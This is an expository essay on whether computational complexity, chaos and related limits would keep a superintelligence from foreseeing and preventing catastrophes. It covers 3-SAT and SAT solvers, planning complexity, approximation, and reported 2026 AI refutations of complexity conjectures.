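# Computational Limits on What a Superintelligence Could Foresee

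## The limits on prediction and what they are said to show about superintelligence

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Its best-known open question is whether fast exact methods exist for a large family of problems. Nobody has found one, and most researchers believe none exists. Weather forecasting faces a different kind of limit. Meteorologists cannot forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead, because small measurement errors grow too quickly. Writers who doubt that a superintelligent machine would be very powerful often cite such results. Their critics answer that people live under the same limits and still predict and prevent a great deal.

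The dispute bears on a common hope that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that tries to do what people want, could protect humanity from catastrophes. These include natural events, such as asteroid impacts, eruptions and new viruses, and human-made ones, such as engineered pathogens, attacks on computer networks and wars. The machine would have to predict events where it can, estimate their probabilities where it cannot, plan with limited resources, and rule out some threats, for instance by showing that a power grid's software has no flaw that an attacker could use. These tasks differ a good deal in difficulty. A forecast concerns one future, but ruling out a threat means making a claim about every possible attack, and a single overlooked case makes that claim false.

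*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that still obeys the physical laws of our universe. Such a machine may have any finite amount of hardware that could physically exist, but it must measure the world with real instruments and calculate in a finite number of steps. It is therefore weaker than the intellect Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew every force and position in nature and for which nothing was uncertain. This generous definition is useful because any limit on such a machine also limits every weaker one.

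A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), uses three games to illustrate how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. Most people learn as children to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could not play it noticeably better. It could play chess noticeably better, and the best programs have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns, and greater intelligence would not change that. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence and catastrophes is about which of these games a given threat resembles.

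### Polynomial time, exponential time and NP-hardness

Complexity theorists describe a problem by the size of its input, usually written $n$: the number of cities on a delivery route, say. They then ask how the number of steps grows with $n$. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of $n$ (times a constant), such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It is exponential if each increase of $n$ by one multiplies the number of steps by a constant factor, as with $2^n$. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need these times:

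| Input size $n$ | $n^2$ steps | $n^3$ steps | $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 microseconds | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 1 second | more than $10^{284}$ years |

Faster hardware barely helps when a method takes $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the input. A computer a million times faster could increase $n$ by only about 20 in the same time. If the method takes $n^2$ steps, the same computer could handle inputs a thousand times larger. Much of the skeptics' case depends on this arithmetic, which applies to a superintelligence's hardware as much as to a laptop.

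The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every input. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, since 300 people make only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all.

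A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Theorists prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to turn any instance of a known NP-hard problem, in polynomial time, into an instance of the new one, so that solving the new one also solves the old. Examples include finding large groups of mutual friends, coloring a map with three colors, and finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

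Whether P equals NP remains open. Basu and Sabin report in the Axios article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) that most computer scientists believe the two differ. They also quote the theorist Scott Aaronson, who now feels that a proof is not far off. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Until someone settles the question, NP-hardness is a conditional barrier because it rules out fast exact methods only if P ≠ NP. Unconditional results exist for restricted kinds of computation. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that no polynomial-size circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of a matrix's entries. Fortnow explains the proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) and describes the question it answers as the algebraic analog of P versus NP.

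Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem need not take fully exponential time. Many theorists used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic puzzle with $n$ true-or-false variables, requires about $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$ greater than zero. In October 2026 Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, and OpenAI announced a refutation at almost the same time. OpenAI's result makes no practical difference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Refuting the hypothesis therefore did not make the puzzles that people need to solve any easier.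 A proof of P ≠ NP could have just as little practical effect. Fortnow points out on the Computational Complexity blog that such a proof could coexist with programs that work fine on the problems people care about, and that P could equal NP by way of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare. Worst and typical cases can differ greatly even in an easy problem such as sorting a list. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares two standard sorting methods. Merge sort never needs more than about $n \log n$ steps, while Quicksort can need about $n^2$ on unlucky lists but is usually faster. Quicksort's weakness matters mainly when an opponent chooses the list, since attackers can slow down a server by sending it the inputs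 that Quicksort handles worst. Similarly, nobody chooses an asteroid's orbit to make it hard to calculate, but someone designing a weapon may search for exactly the case that the defender's methods miss.

### The skeptics' argument

Skeptics also draw on three results from outside the theory of NP-hardness. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it. Forecasting such a process requires a computer that gets through the steps faster than the process does. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all search or learning methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Skeptics take this to mean that no method, however intelligent, can be good at everything. Chaos is the exponential growth of small differences in the starting state of a deterministic system.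 Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits prediction for any reasoner, since no measurement is perfectly precise.

With any of these results in the place of X, the argument runs as follows:

1. Foreseeing and preventing catastrophes requires solving problems of type X.
2. Problems of type X are intractable for any computer that obeys the laws of physics.
3. A superintelligence is, or can do no more than, such a computer.
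4. So no superintelligence has that foresight.

Versions of this argument have circulated for years, often with somewhat different conclusions. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, observed that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet computational chemistry is still hard because the computing it requires grows so steeply with the size of the problem. Naam inferred that AI systems could not improve themselves explosively. Nathan Myhrvold argued that people will always have work because some problems will always be difficult for computers. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose case AI Impacts summarizes, hold that intelligence gives less of an advantage the longer the time horizon. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests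 that this could be because leaders are also selected for charisma, and judges that the argument reduces the expected advantage of a superintelligence, but not to near zero.

Gwern's main answer is that a small advantage can have large effects. A horse wins a race by a fraction of a second, and a chess program that is slightly better at each move wins nearly every match. This is a good reply to the claim that AI could not outdo people, but it helps less with protecting humanity, where the threat is often not a person. A forecast of an asteroid's path has to be accurate enough in absolute terms, and being slightly better than the astronomers' forecast may not be enough.

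A more damaging problem for the skeptic is that the argument works only if the same X makes both of the first two premises true. In vaccine distribution, for example, finding the best delivery schedule for any possible road network is NP-hard, so the second premise holds if P ≠ NP. But saving lives requires only a decent schedule for one actual country, which is a different and much easier problem. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that the argument also seems to prove too much, since the same reasoning would apply to humans, who plainly do plan. A skeptic can argue instead that people have already found most of the regularity in the world, so what remains is unpredictable for everyone. That may be true for some subjects, but it would need evidence for each one, which a theorem about computation does not supply.

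### Four ways around an intractable problem

One way around these limits is to approximate. Chemists cannot solve the exact physics of large molecules, so they use simplified equations, and Gwern notes that the last fraction of a percent of optimality can take enormous amounts of computing. How much approximation helps depends on the problem. Theorists have proved that for some problems even a close approximation is NP-hard, and for some purposes, such as finding the one key that opens a lock, a nearly right answer is useless.

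One can also rely on typical instances being easier than the worst case. Companies plan delivery routes every day with methods that would fail on maps designed to defeat them, because real maps are not designed that way. This approach performs well on average but offers no guarantee, so it is more useful for planning than for ruling out threats. It is also less reliable when an adversary chooses the instance.

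It is often possible to choose a different problem. In an example from Gwern, warehouse robots need not match a human worker's eyesight if the owner puts barcode tags on the floor. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made the same point about forecasting, arguing that someone with an aligned oracle, a machine that only answers questions, would not ask it to predict unpredictable things. City officials who cannot learn the date of the next earthquake can still find out which buildings would collapse. The substitute may be expensive, though, since strengthening every weak building costs far more than emptying the city on the right day.

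In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that "we are running out of examples" of real-world problems that still need P = NP. He asks what P = NP would make possible, other than breaking codes, that other means do not. His question concerns only how much computation problems take. A proof of P = NP would not make measurements, such as temperature readings, more accurate.

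The last reply is to control a process instead of predicting it. The physicist Freeman Dyson attributed the idea to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, can swing chaotically, but a rapid vibration makes it stand upright and stay there. Good pinball players keep the ball where their flippers can direct it. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* therefore argued that the ball's unpredictability does not imply a limit on the player's skill, because the calculation behind it describes a table with no player. The objection seems right, but control requires some means of acting on the process, usually continuously. AI Impacts notes that steering the weather by seeding clouds would require adjusting the inputs daily. When the unstable process is a society, its members may also not want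 a machine to control them, and an aligned machine would have to respect that.

### Where the limits come from

A forecast can fail for reasons that have little to do with each other, and the theorems about computing address only some of them.

The most obvious limit on prediction is missing information, either because nobody has measured the relevant quantity or because nobody can. Heninger and Johnson mention the finite precision of instruments, outside influences that the forecaster has not considered, thermal noise and quantum effects. Better instruments reduce some of this uncertainty, but no instrument removes all of it.

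Complexity theory studies the limit set by the amount of computation a problem requires. In a logic puzzle, the input contains all the necessary information, the rules are exact, and the only obstacle is the length of the calculation. Predicting a catastrophe is rarely like this. Simulations of the atmosphere, for example, are limited by available computing power and by other factors.

Model error, the difference between a model and the real process, also limits prediction. A theory that has worked under familiar conditions may fail outside them, and a faster computer will only work out the wrong model's consequences more exactly. A superintelligence might well think of a better model, but it would still need observations to tell which of several plausible models is right.

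Finally, some outcomes depend on the forecast. If traders see a forecast that a share price will rise on Friday, they buy on Thursday and the Friday rise disappears. A forecaster with excellent data and a fast computer can still be wrong unless they account for the forecast's own effect.

The limits are worth distinguishing because each calls for a different remedy. Depending on the limit, the remedy may be a new satellite, a faster algorithm, an experiment, or careful choice of who is told the prediction.

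### An AI developer's list

Some people who are optimistic about AI also think that intelligence has limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, expects AI to bring enormous benefits within five to ten years of reaching a certain level, but he also lists five factors that would hold it back. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. More intelligence may add little to a project that lacks something else, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

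One factor is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must be done in sequence, so a project such as curing cancer may take a minimum amount of time regardless of intelligence. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. A third is intrinsic complexity, which includes chaotic systems, where even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. The remaining factors are human constraints, including laws and people's reluctance to change their habits, and the laws of physics, which forbid travel faster than light and set a minimum energy for erasing a bit.

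The list only partly overlaps with the four sources of failed forecasts. The need for data corresponds to both missing information and the difficulty of correcting a model. But slow experiments and human constraints mostly limit what one can do about a threat after foreseeing it. A superintelligence might identify a dangerous virus within hours and then wait weeks for cells to grow in a dish. NP-hardness is not on the list, which suggests that a person who builds these systems gives it little weight.

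Amodei's limits are less firm than theorems, and he presents the list as a guess. He also has in mind a weaker AI than Heninger and Johnson's superintelligence. His is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. A stronger system might overcome obstacles that stop this one. Amodei expects AI to get around many of them over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on animals. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he still concedes too much, and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable. The commenter may well be right about a threat that is decades away, such as an asteroid discovered early, because there is time to build new instruments and try new methods. An epidemic that doubles every few days leaves much less time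 for this, so the obstacles that exist at the start matter most.

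## Logic puzzles and planning: problems with no known fast exact method

Amodei's list of limits omits NP-hardness, which complexity theorists have studied for half a century. Their usual starting point is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with $n$ variables, each either true or false, and a list of rules. Each rule names three variables and a value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three takes its named value. The task is to find a setting of the variables that satisfies every rule, or to show that none exists.

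Suppose a city has four storm shelters, A, B, C and D, and officials must decide which to open:

1. If A and B are both open, C must be open too, because only C has a kitchen big enough to feed both.
2. A, B and C cannot all be open, because they share two generators.
3. If A is open and B is closed, D must be open to take the overflow.
4. If D is open, B or C must be open, because D has no nurses of its own.
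5. At least one of A, B and C must be open.

These are all 3-SAT rules in ordinary words. The first, for example, means that A is closed, or B is closed, or C is open. The four shelters can be open or closed in 16 combinations, and each rule excludes two of them. One combination (only D open) breaks two rules, so the five rules exclude nine combinations and leave seven, including the one where only B is open.

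Theorists care about this puzzle because Stephen Cook proved in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently soon afterwards, that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into it, which makes 3-SAT NP-hard. The translation starts from the program that checks a proposed solution. It creates a variable for every bit of that program's memory at every step, and writes rules that make each step follow from the one before. A setting of the variables that satisfies all the rules describes a successful check, including the solution being checked.

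### The cost of trying every combination

The obvious method is to try all the settings, and every extra variable doubles their number. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang. He based this on the universe's age and energy, because quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. A puzzle with 400 variables has $2^{400}$ settings, or about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$. Even if every operation had tested one setting, the universe would have tested less than half of them.

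A data center that tested $10^{21}$ settings per second could test every setting of a puzzle with about 94 variables in a year. Using the entire universe as a computer for its whole history would raise that limit to only about four times as many variables, and a trillion such universes would add another 40.

Well before 2026, theorists had a faster method than exhaustive search. The PPSZ algorithm, named after its inventors Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane, solves any 3-SAT puzzle with $n$ variables in about $1.307^n$ steps. The number of steps still grows exponentially, but $10^{120}$ operations are enough for roughly 1,030 variables, about two and a half times the exhaustive-search limit of 400. This bound holds even for the worst possible puzzle. Programs that give up that guarantee can solve much larger puzzles.

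### How SAT solvers avoid most of the search

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). In the shelter example, suppose the solver guesses that A is open and then that B is open. Rule 1 now forces C open, but rule 2 forces it closed. The solver traces this conflict to the two guesses and adds a new rule that A and B are never both open, which removes four of the 16 combinations. With A still open, the new rule forces B closed, rule 3 then forces D open, and rule 4 forces C open, which gives a solution after one conflict.

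In a puzzle with 100 variables, a learned rule that forbids one combination of values for two of them removes a quarter of all $2^{100}$ settings. Engineering puzzles contain many such rules because people design circuits and programs in modules that interact in limited ways. The annual SAT Competition gives each program 5,000 seconds per puzzle, and some of its industrial puzzles have more than a million variables. *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (Rungta, 2022) describes how Amazon uses solvers built on the same technique to check customers' access policies, for instance to find out whether a stranger could read a private file.

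Solvers have also settled questions that nobody could answer otherwise. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ have the same color. This is a 3-SAT puzzle with 7,825 variables and about $10^{2355}$ possible settings. Their solver showed in about two days, on 800 processor cores, that no such coloring exists. The proof took up 200 terabytes, whereas a coloring, if one existed, would have fit in a kilobyte. The same asymmetry affects protection against catastrophes, because a plan that works is usually short and easy to check, while a proof that no attack can succeed may be enormous.

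Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Randomly generated rules, at about 4.27 per variable, can make it very hard to prove that a puzzle with only a few hundred variables has no solution. Some puzzles with an obvious answer are also hard for solvers. If there are 21 patients and 20 single beds, simple counting shows that someone will not get a bed. Written as a logic puzzle, this has 420 variables, one for each pairing of a patient with a bed. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for puzzles of this kind, the length of any proof that only combines existing rules into new ones, as a basic CDCL solver does, grows exponentially with the number of beds.

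The hospital puzzle supports both sides of the dispute over superintelligence. It is provably exponentially hard for one method of reasoning, but looking at the problem differently removes the difficulty. A very intelligent machine might find such shortcuts where people see none. But a given puzzle may not have a shortcut, and nobody has found one for random puzzles.

### Why planning is harder

A plan is a sequence of actions, unlike the single setting that solves a SAT puzzle. Computer scientists describe a classical planning problem with a list of facts that can each be true or false, such as "the bridge is open" or "truck 7 has fuel". Each action requires some facts to hold and makes some facts true or false. The planner knows the starting state exactly, every action has a predictable effect, and nothing changes except through these actions. The question is whether any sequence of actions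 leads to the goal.

With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ possible states, and the shortest plan may need to pass through a large share of them. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs, needs $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks. At one move per second, 64 disks would take 585 billion years. Nobody can check such a plan quickly because reading it takes too long, so classical planning does not appear to belong to NP.

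Planning belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. To find out whether a plan of at most $2^k$ steps leads from one state to another, the computer goes through every possible halfway state and checks whether a plan of at most $2^{k-1}$ steps covers each half. It splits each half in the same way. It stores only one state per level of splitting, so a problem with 100 facts needs about 10,000 bits of working memory, little more than a kilobyte, but the method may take $2^{10,100}$ computational steps.

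Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. This holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Video games show how small changes to the rules affect computational difficulty. *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists the question of whether a Super Mario Brothers player can reach a given level as NP-complete. It lists other versions as PSPACE-complete and still others as undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case.

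Bylander's theorem is hard to use as an argument against superintelligence because it covers plans of any length, including plans too long to carry out, such as one that takes 585 billion years. If the planner considers only plans of reasonable length, say at most $n^2$ steps, the problem is in NP and can be translated into a SAT puzzle with one variable for each fact and each action at each step. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced this translation in 1992. A problem with 500 facts, 500 possible actions and 100 time steps becomes a puzzle with about 100,000 variables, which is well within the range of industrial solvers if its structure is favorable.

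Bylander also showed that a computer can quickly decide whether a plan exists if actions require only that facts be true and never make facts false. Real actions do make facts false, since a truck that drives to the hospital is no longer at the depot. But many planning programs solve a simplified version of the problem that ignores this at every stage, and use the length of the solution to estimate how far away the goal is. The estimate can be badly wrong, but the programs still work well on many practical problems.

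### Planning when the outcome is uncertain

Classical planning leaves out the most important feature of a catastrophe, that nobody knows exactly what is happening or what an action will do. Mathematicians usually model chance with a Markov decision process. In each state the planner chooses an action, which leads to various next states with known probabilities. Because the outcome varies, the planner needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each state that might arise.

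Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that a planner that always knows the current state can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. If it receives only partial information, such as a few test results in an epidemic, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, even when the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. The right action may then depend on everything observed so far. After 50 yes-or-no observations there are about $10^{15}$ possible histories, and a policy has to cover them all. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that, however long the planner prepared in advance, it probably could not follow the best policy with only quick calculations along the way.

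Planning can be hard even when the planner sees everything. Thirty yes-or-no facts make about a billion states, so a method that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the number of facts. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that, for a problem described by its facts and with no limit on the horizon, deciding whether a good enough policy exists is complete for exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time method, whatever the answer to P versus NP, which makes this one of the few unconditional results about planning that a skeptic can cite.

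In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon went further. They proved that it is undecidable whether a planner with limited observations and no time limit has any plan that reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. More computing power does not help, and this remains true even if the planner would accept a rough answer.

| Planning problem | Horizon | Question | Difficulty |
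|---|---|---|---|
| Certain effects, known state | Unlimited | Does any plan reach the goal? | PSPACE-complete |
| Certain effects, known state | Polynomial | Does any plan reach the goal? | NP-complete |
| Chance effects, known state | Finite, or unlimited with discounting | What is the best policy? | Polynomial in the number of states |
| Chance effects, known state, described by facts | Unlimited | Is any policy good enough? | Complete for exponential time |
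| Chance effects, partial observation | At most the number of states | Does any policy reach a given expected cost? | PSPACE-complete |
| Chance effects, partial observation | Unlimited | Does any plan succeed with a probability above the threshold? | Undecidable |

The problem becomes decidable once the horizon is finite, since a computer can in principle check every policy. Discounting, which gives later results less weight, makes it possible to approximate the best value even over an infinite horizon. If each step counts 5 percent less than the one before, everything after step 200 makes up less than one part in 20,000 of the total. By ignoring everything after a late enough step, the planner can come as close to the best value as it likes, although an exact comparison with a threshold remains undecidable. Someone who wants to protect humanity for all time may object to discounting, because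 it treats a catastrophe in the distant future as almost irrelevant. In practice, though, people can make plans for a century and revise them later.

Even a policy that is only close to the best can be hard to find in the worst case. Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 2001 that, for several kinds of partially observed problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee such a policy unless complexity classes such as P and PSPACE are equal. A planner can still do well without a guarantee, and governments already prepare for floods and epidemics without one. The theorems rule out a machine that finds the best response to every possible emergency in a practical time, but they do not show how much better than a government a machine could do in the emergencies that actually happen.

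### The conjectures that fell in October 2026

Apart from Littman's theorem and the undecidability result, these hardness results depend on unproven assumptions. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. Theorists also rely on more precise conjectures about how much time a problem needs, and AI models refuted three of the best-known ones within a month.

Two of them concerned problems that computers already solve fairly quickly. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three integers in a list of $n$ add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two of the $n$ points in a network, such as a road map, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. For decades most theorists believed that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM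 and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which Williams (2026) wrote with Josh Alman, gives methods that take about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for 3SUM and $n^{2.9995}$ for all-pairs shortest paths. According to Aaronson (2026), an Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea, and the company let the two researchers work out a readable version.

For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces $10^{12}$ steps to about $9.89 \times 10^{11}$, or about 1 percent fewer. For shortest paths in a network with a million points, the reduction is about 0.7 percent. These figures ignore constant factors, which could easily be large enough to make the new methods slower. Halving the time for 3SUM, again ignoring constants, would require a list of about $10^{376}$ numbers.

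The third was the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Anthropic's internal model found an algorithm that refutes it on October 16, without human input, while writing 14 million tokens (pieces of words). OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Both companies checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

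Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as a polynomial multiplied by

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

Exhaustive search has $n$ in the exponent. The new method multiplies this exponent by $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which eventually shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and no hidden constant, this factor is exactly 1 when $n$ is 65,536, so there is no gain. At a million variables it is about 0.97, which reduces $2^{1,000,000}$ steps to roughly $2^{967,000}$.

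The actual algorithm needs far larger inputs before it gains anything. Szeider's threshold of $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (clauses are the puzzle's rules), a number with more than 39,000 digits, applies to the version in an appendix of OpenAI's paper. The main version does no better than trying every setting until a puzzle has at least $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL at solving SAT puzzles in practice.

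The refutation does not extend to all of NP either. Translating another problem into 3-SAT usually creates many extra variables, which cancel the small gain. Fortnow pointed out that the best methods for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through $n$ cities, still take roughly $2^n$ steps. Getting faster methods for everything in NP this way would require solving 3-SAT in $2^{n^{o(1)}}$ steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. OpenAI's result is far from that.

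Such conjectures now deserve less confidence. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many other methods were about as fast as possible, including the obvious way of finding a group of $k$ mutual friends in a network. Those conclusions may still be true, but this argument no longer supports them. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, published a note from two years earlier endorsing all three conjectures. He now proposes weaker ones, for example that 3SUM cannot be solved in fewer than about $n^{1.5}$ steps, "at least until AI gives" a slightly faster method.

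Gasarch's old note also explains why P ≠ NP may be safer than the conjectures that fell. The evidence for P ≠ NP and the fallen conjectures included many people's failure to find a faster method, and AI has made such evidence look weaker. But a fast method for SAT would also give fast methods for every other problem in NP, including tens of thousands of known problems. A faster method for 3SUM yields faster methods for only some 15 or 20 equivalent problems, so its existence was always more plausible.

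People are still working through the proofs. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (China Science Daily) that OpenAI asked the theorist Ryan Williams to lead efforts to understand and check its result, and that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version they received completely unreadable. The group plans to write a proof that people can follow in full. Anyone who relies on a superintelligence to rule out threats could similarly end up with a proof that a computer has checked but nobody understands.

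### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026. Two of the theorists who have written most about it expect the answer to be P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how long the problem will stay open. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent. It had been 97 percent, dropped to 95 when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, and rose to 96 after the proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analog of P ≠ NP.

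In early October, Aaronson took some comfort that P ≠ NP was missing from the 372 solutions OpenAI released, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 open problems. By November 25, he felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, attributes the change to OpenAI's new proof that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices requires about $n^{9/4}$ steps, which is how many steps a method it had published in October takes. He had never expected that kind of lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

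Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of OpenAI's October results brought a solution to P versus NP any closer. In December he wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that pointing language models at the problem is like getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. He argued that a proof that P ≠ NP has to exclude every possible fast algorithm, including ones that do nothing resembling a search, and that nobody has a way to reason about them all. A commenter replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics within months, and that the Kepler conjecture, which concerns every possible way of packing spheres, must once have looked just as hopeless.

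The commenter has a point, and Fortnow's record at predicting AI's progress supports it somewhat. In June, Fortnow (2026) complained in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that no AI would give him a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. By early November he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, and later that month Anthropic published a Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP. But his mathematical reason does not depend on that record. In the same post, he suggested first proving something far simpler than P ≠ NP, such as that SAT has no algorithm that takes about $n^2$ steps, and he expected nobody to manage even that.

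A proof of P ≠ NP would also support the skeptic less than the calculation about the universe suggests. It would show only that the number of steps for 3-SAT must eventually outgrow every fixed power of $n$. A method that took $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps would meet that condition, yet it would need only about $3 \times 10^{22}$ steps for a puzzle with 400 variables. The data center that could exhaust 94 variables in a year would finish in about half a minute. Nobody knows such a method, and it may not exist. But to conclude that no computer could ever solve the hardest puzzles with a few thousand variables, a skeptic needs a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

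## Routes, cuts and protein structures: when approximate answers are good enough

Most of the hardness results for logic puzzles and planning concern exact answers. A planner who cannot find the best plan can look for a fairly good one, and critics of the skeptics' argument rely heavily on this reply. Approximation works very well for some problems and provably fails for others.

### Naam, Walsh and Gwern

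Naam applied the argument to building better minds. Suppose the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the team's work, which is enough to design a mind only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 percent of the machine's own level, so no explosion follows. Naam thought the difficulty might even grow exponentially, as he took it to do for the traveling salesman problem and some kinds of protein folding. The computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that even exponential improvements in computers cannot overcome computational complexity, which may therefore limit superintelligent machines too. Walsh was arguing against a runaway increase in intelligence and did not claim that machines would never surpass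 people.

Gwern objects that Naam's machine could copy itself instead of designing something worse, and that the 70 percent figure assumes a fixed amount of computing. These objections concern how a superintelligence might arise, but Gwern also reconstructs from the exchange a general argument that bears on foresight. The argument is that most problems an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so the agent can solve only small ones. The best agent can then solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and gains only slightly from doing so.

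Gwern disputes every step of the skeptic's argument. The hardness proofs assume that the agent needs an exact answer in every case, which it rarely does. Better code and more hardware may also give one agent a substantial advantage, letting it handle problems ten times larger than another can, if the running time of its methods grows like $n^2$ or $n^3$. But extra hardware barely helps a method that takes $2^n$ steps, so the skeptic is right on this point about the worst problems.

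Gwern also estimates that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but would have won about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Small advantages in foresight add up in the same way when many decisions contribute to the outcome, as when a health agency makes slightly better decisions every week of an epidemic.

Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor machines are omnipotent, and that anyone who uses it to argue that AI is limited must analyze particular tasks. Two of Naam's own examples are a good place to start.

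### The traveling salesman problem

The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, and 85,900 cities allow more than $10^{386,000}$ different tours. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues nevertheless found a tour through 85,900 points that a laser had to visit while making a computer chip, and proved that none is shorter. The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. In 2025 Cook and three colleagues did the same for a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea.

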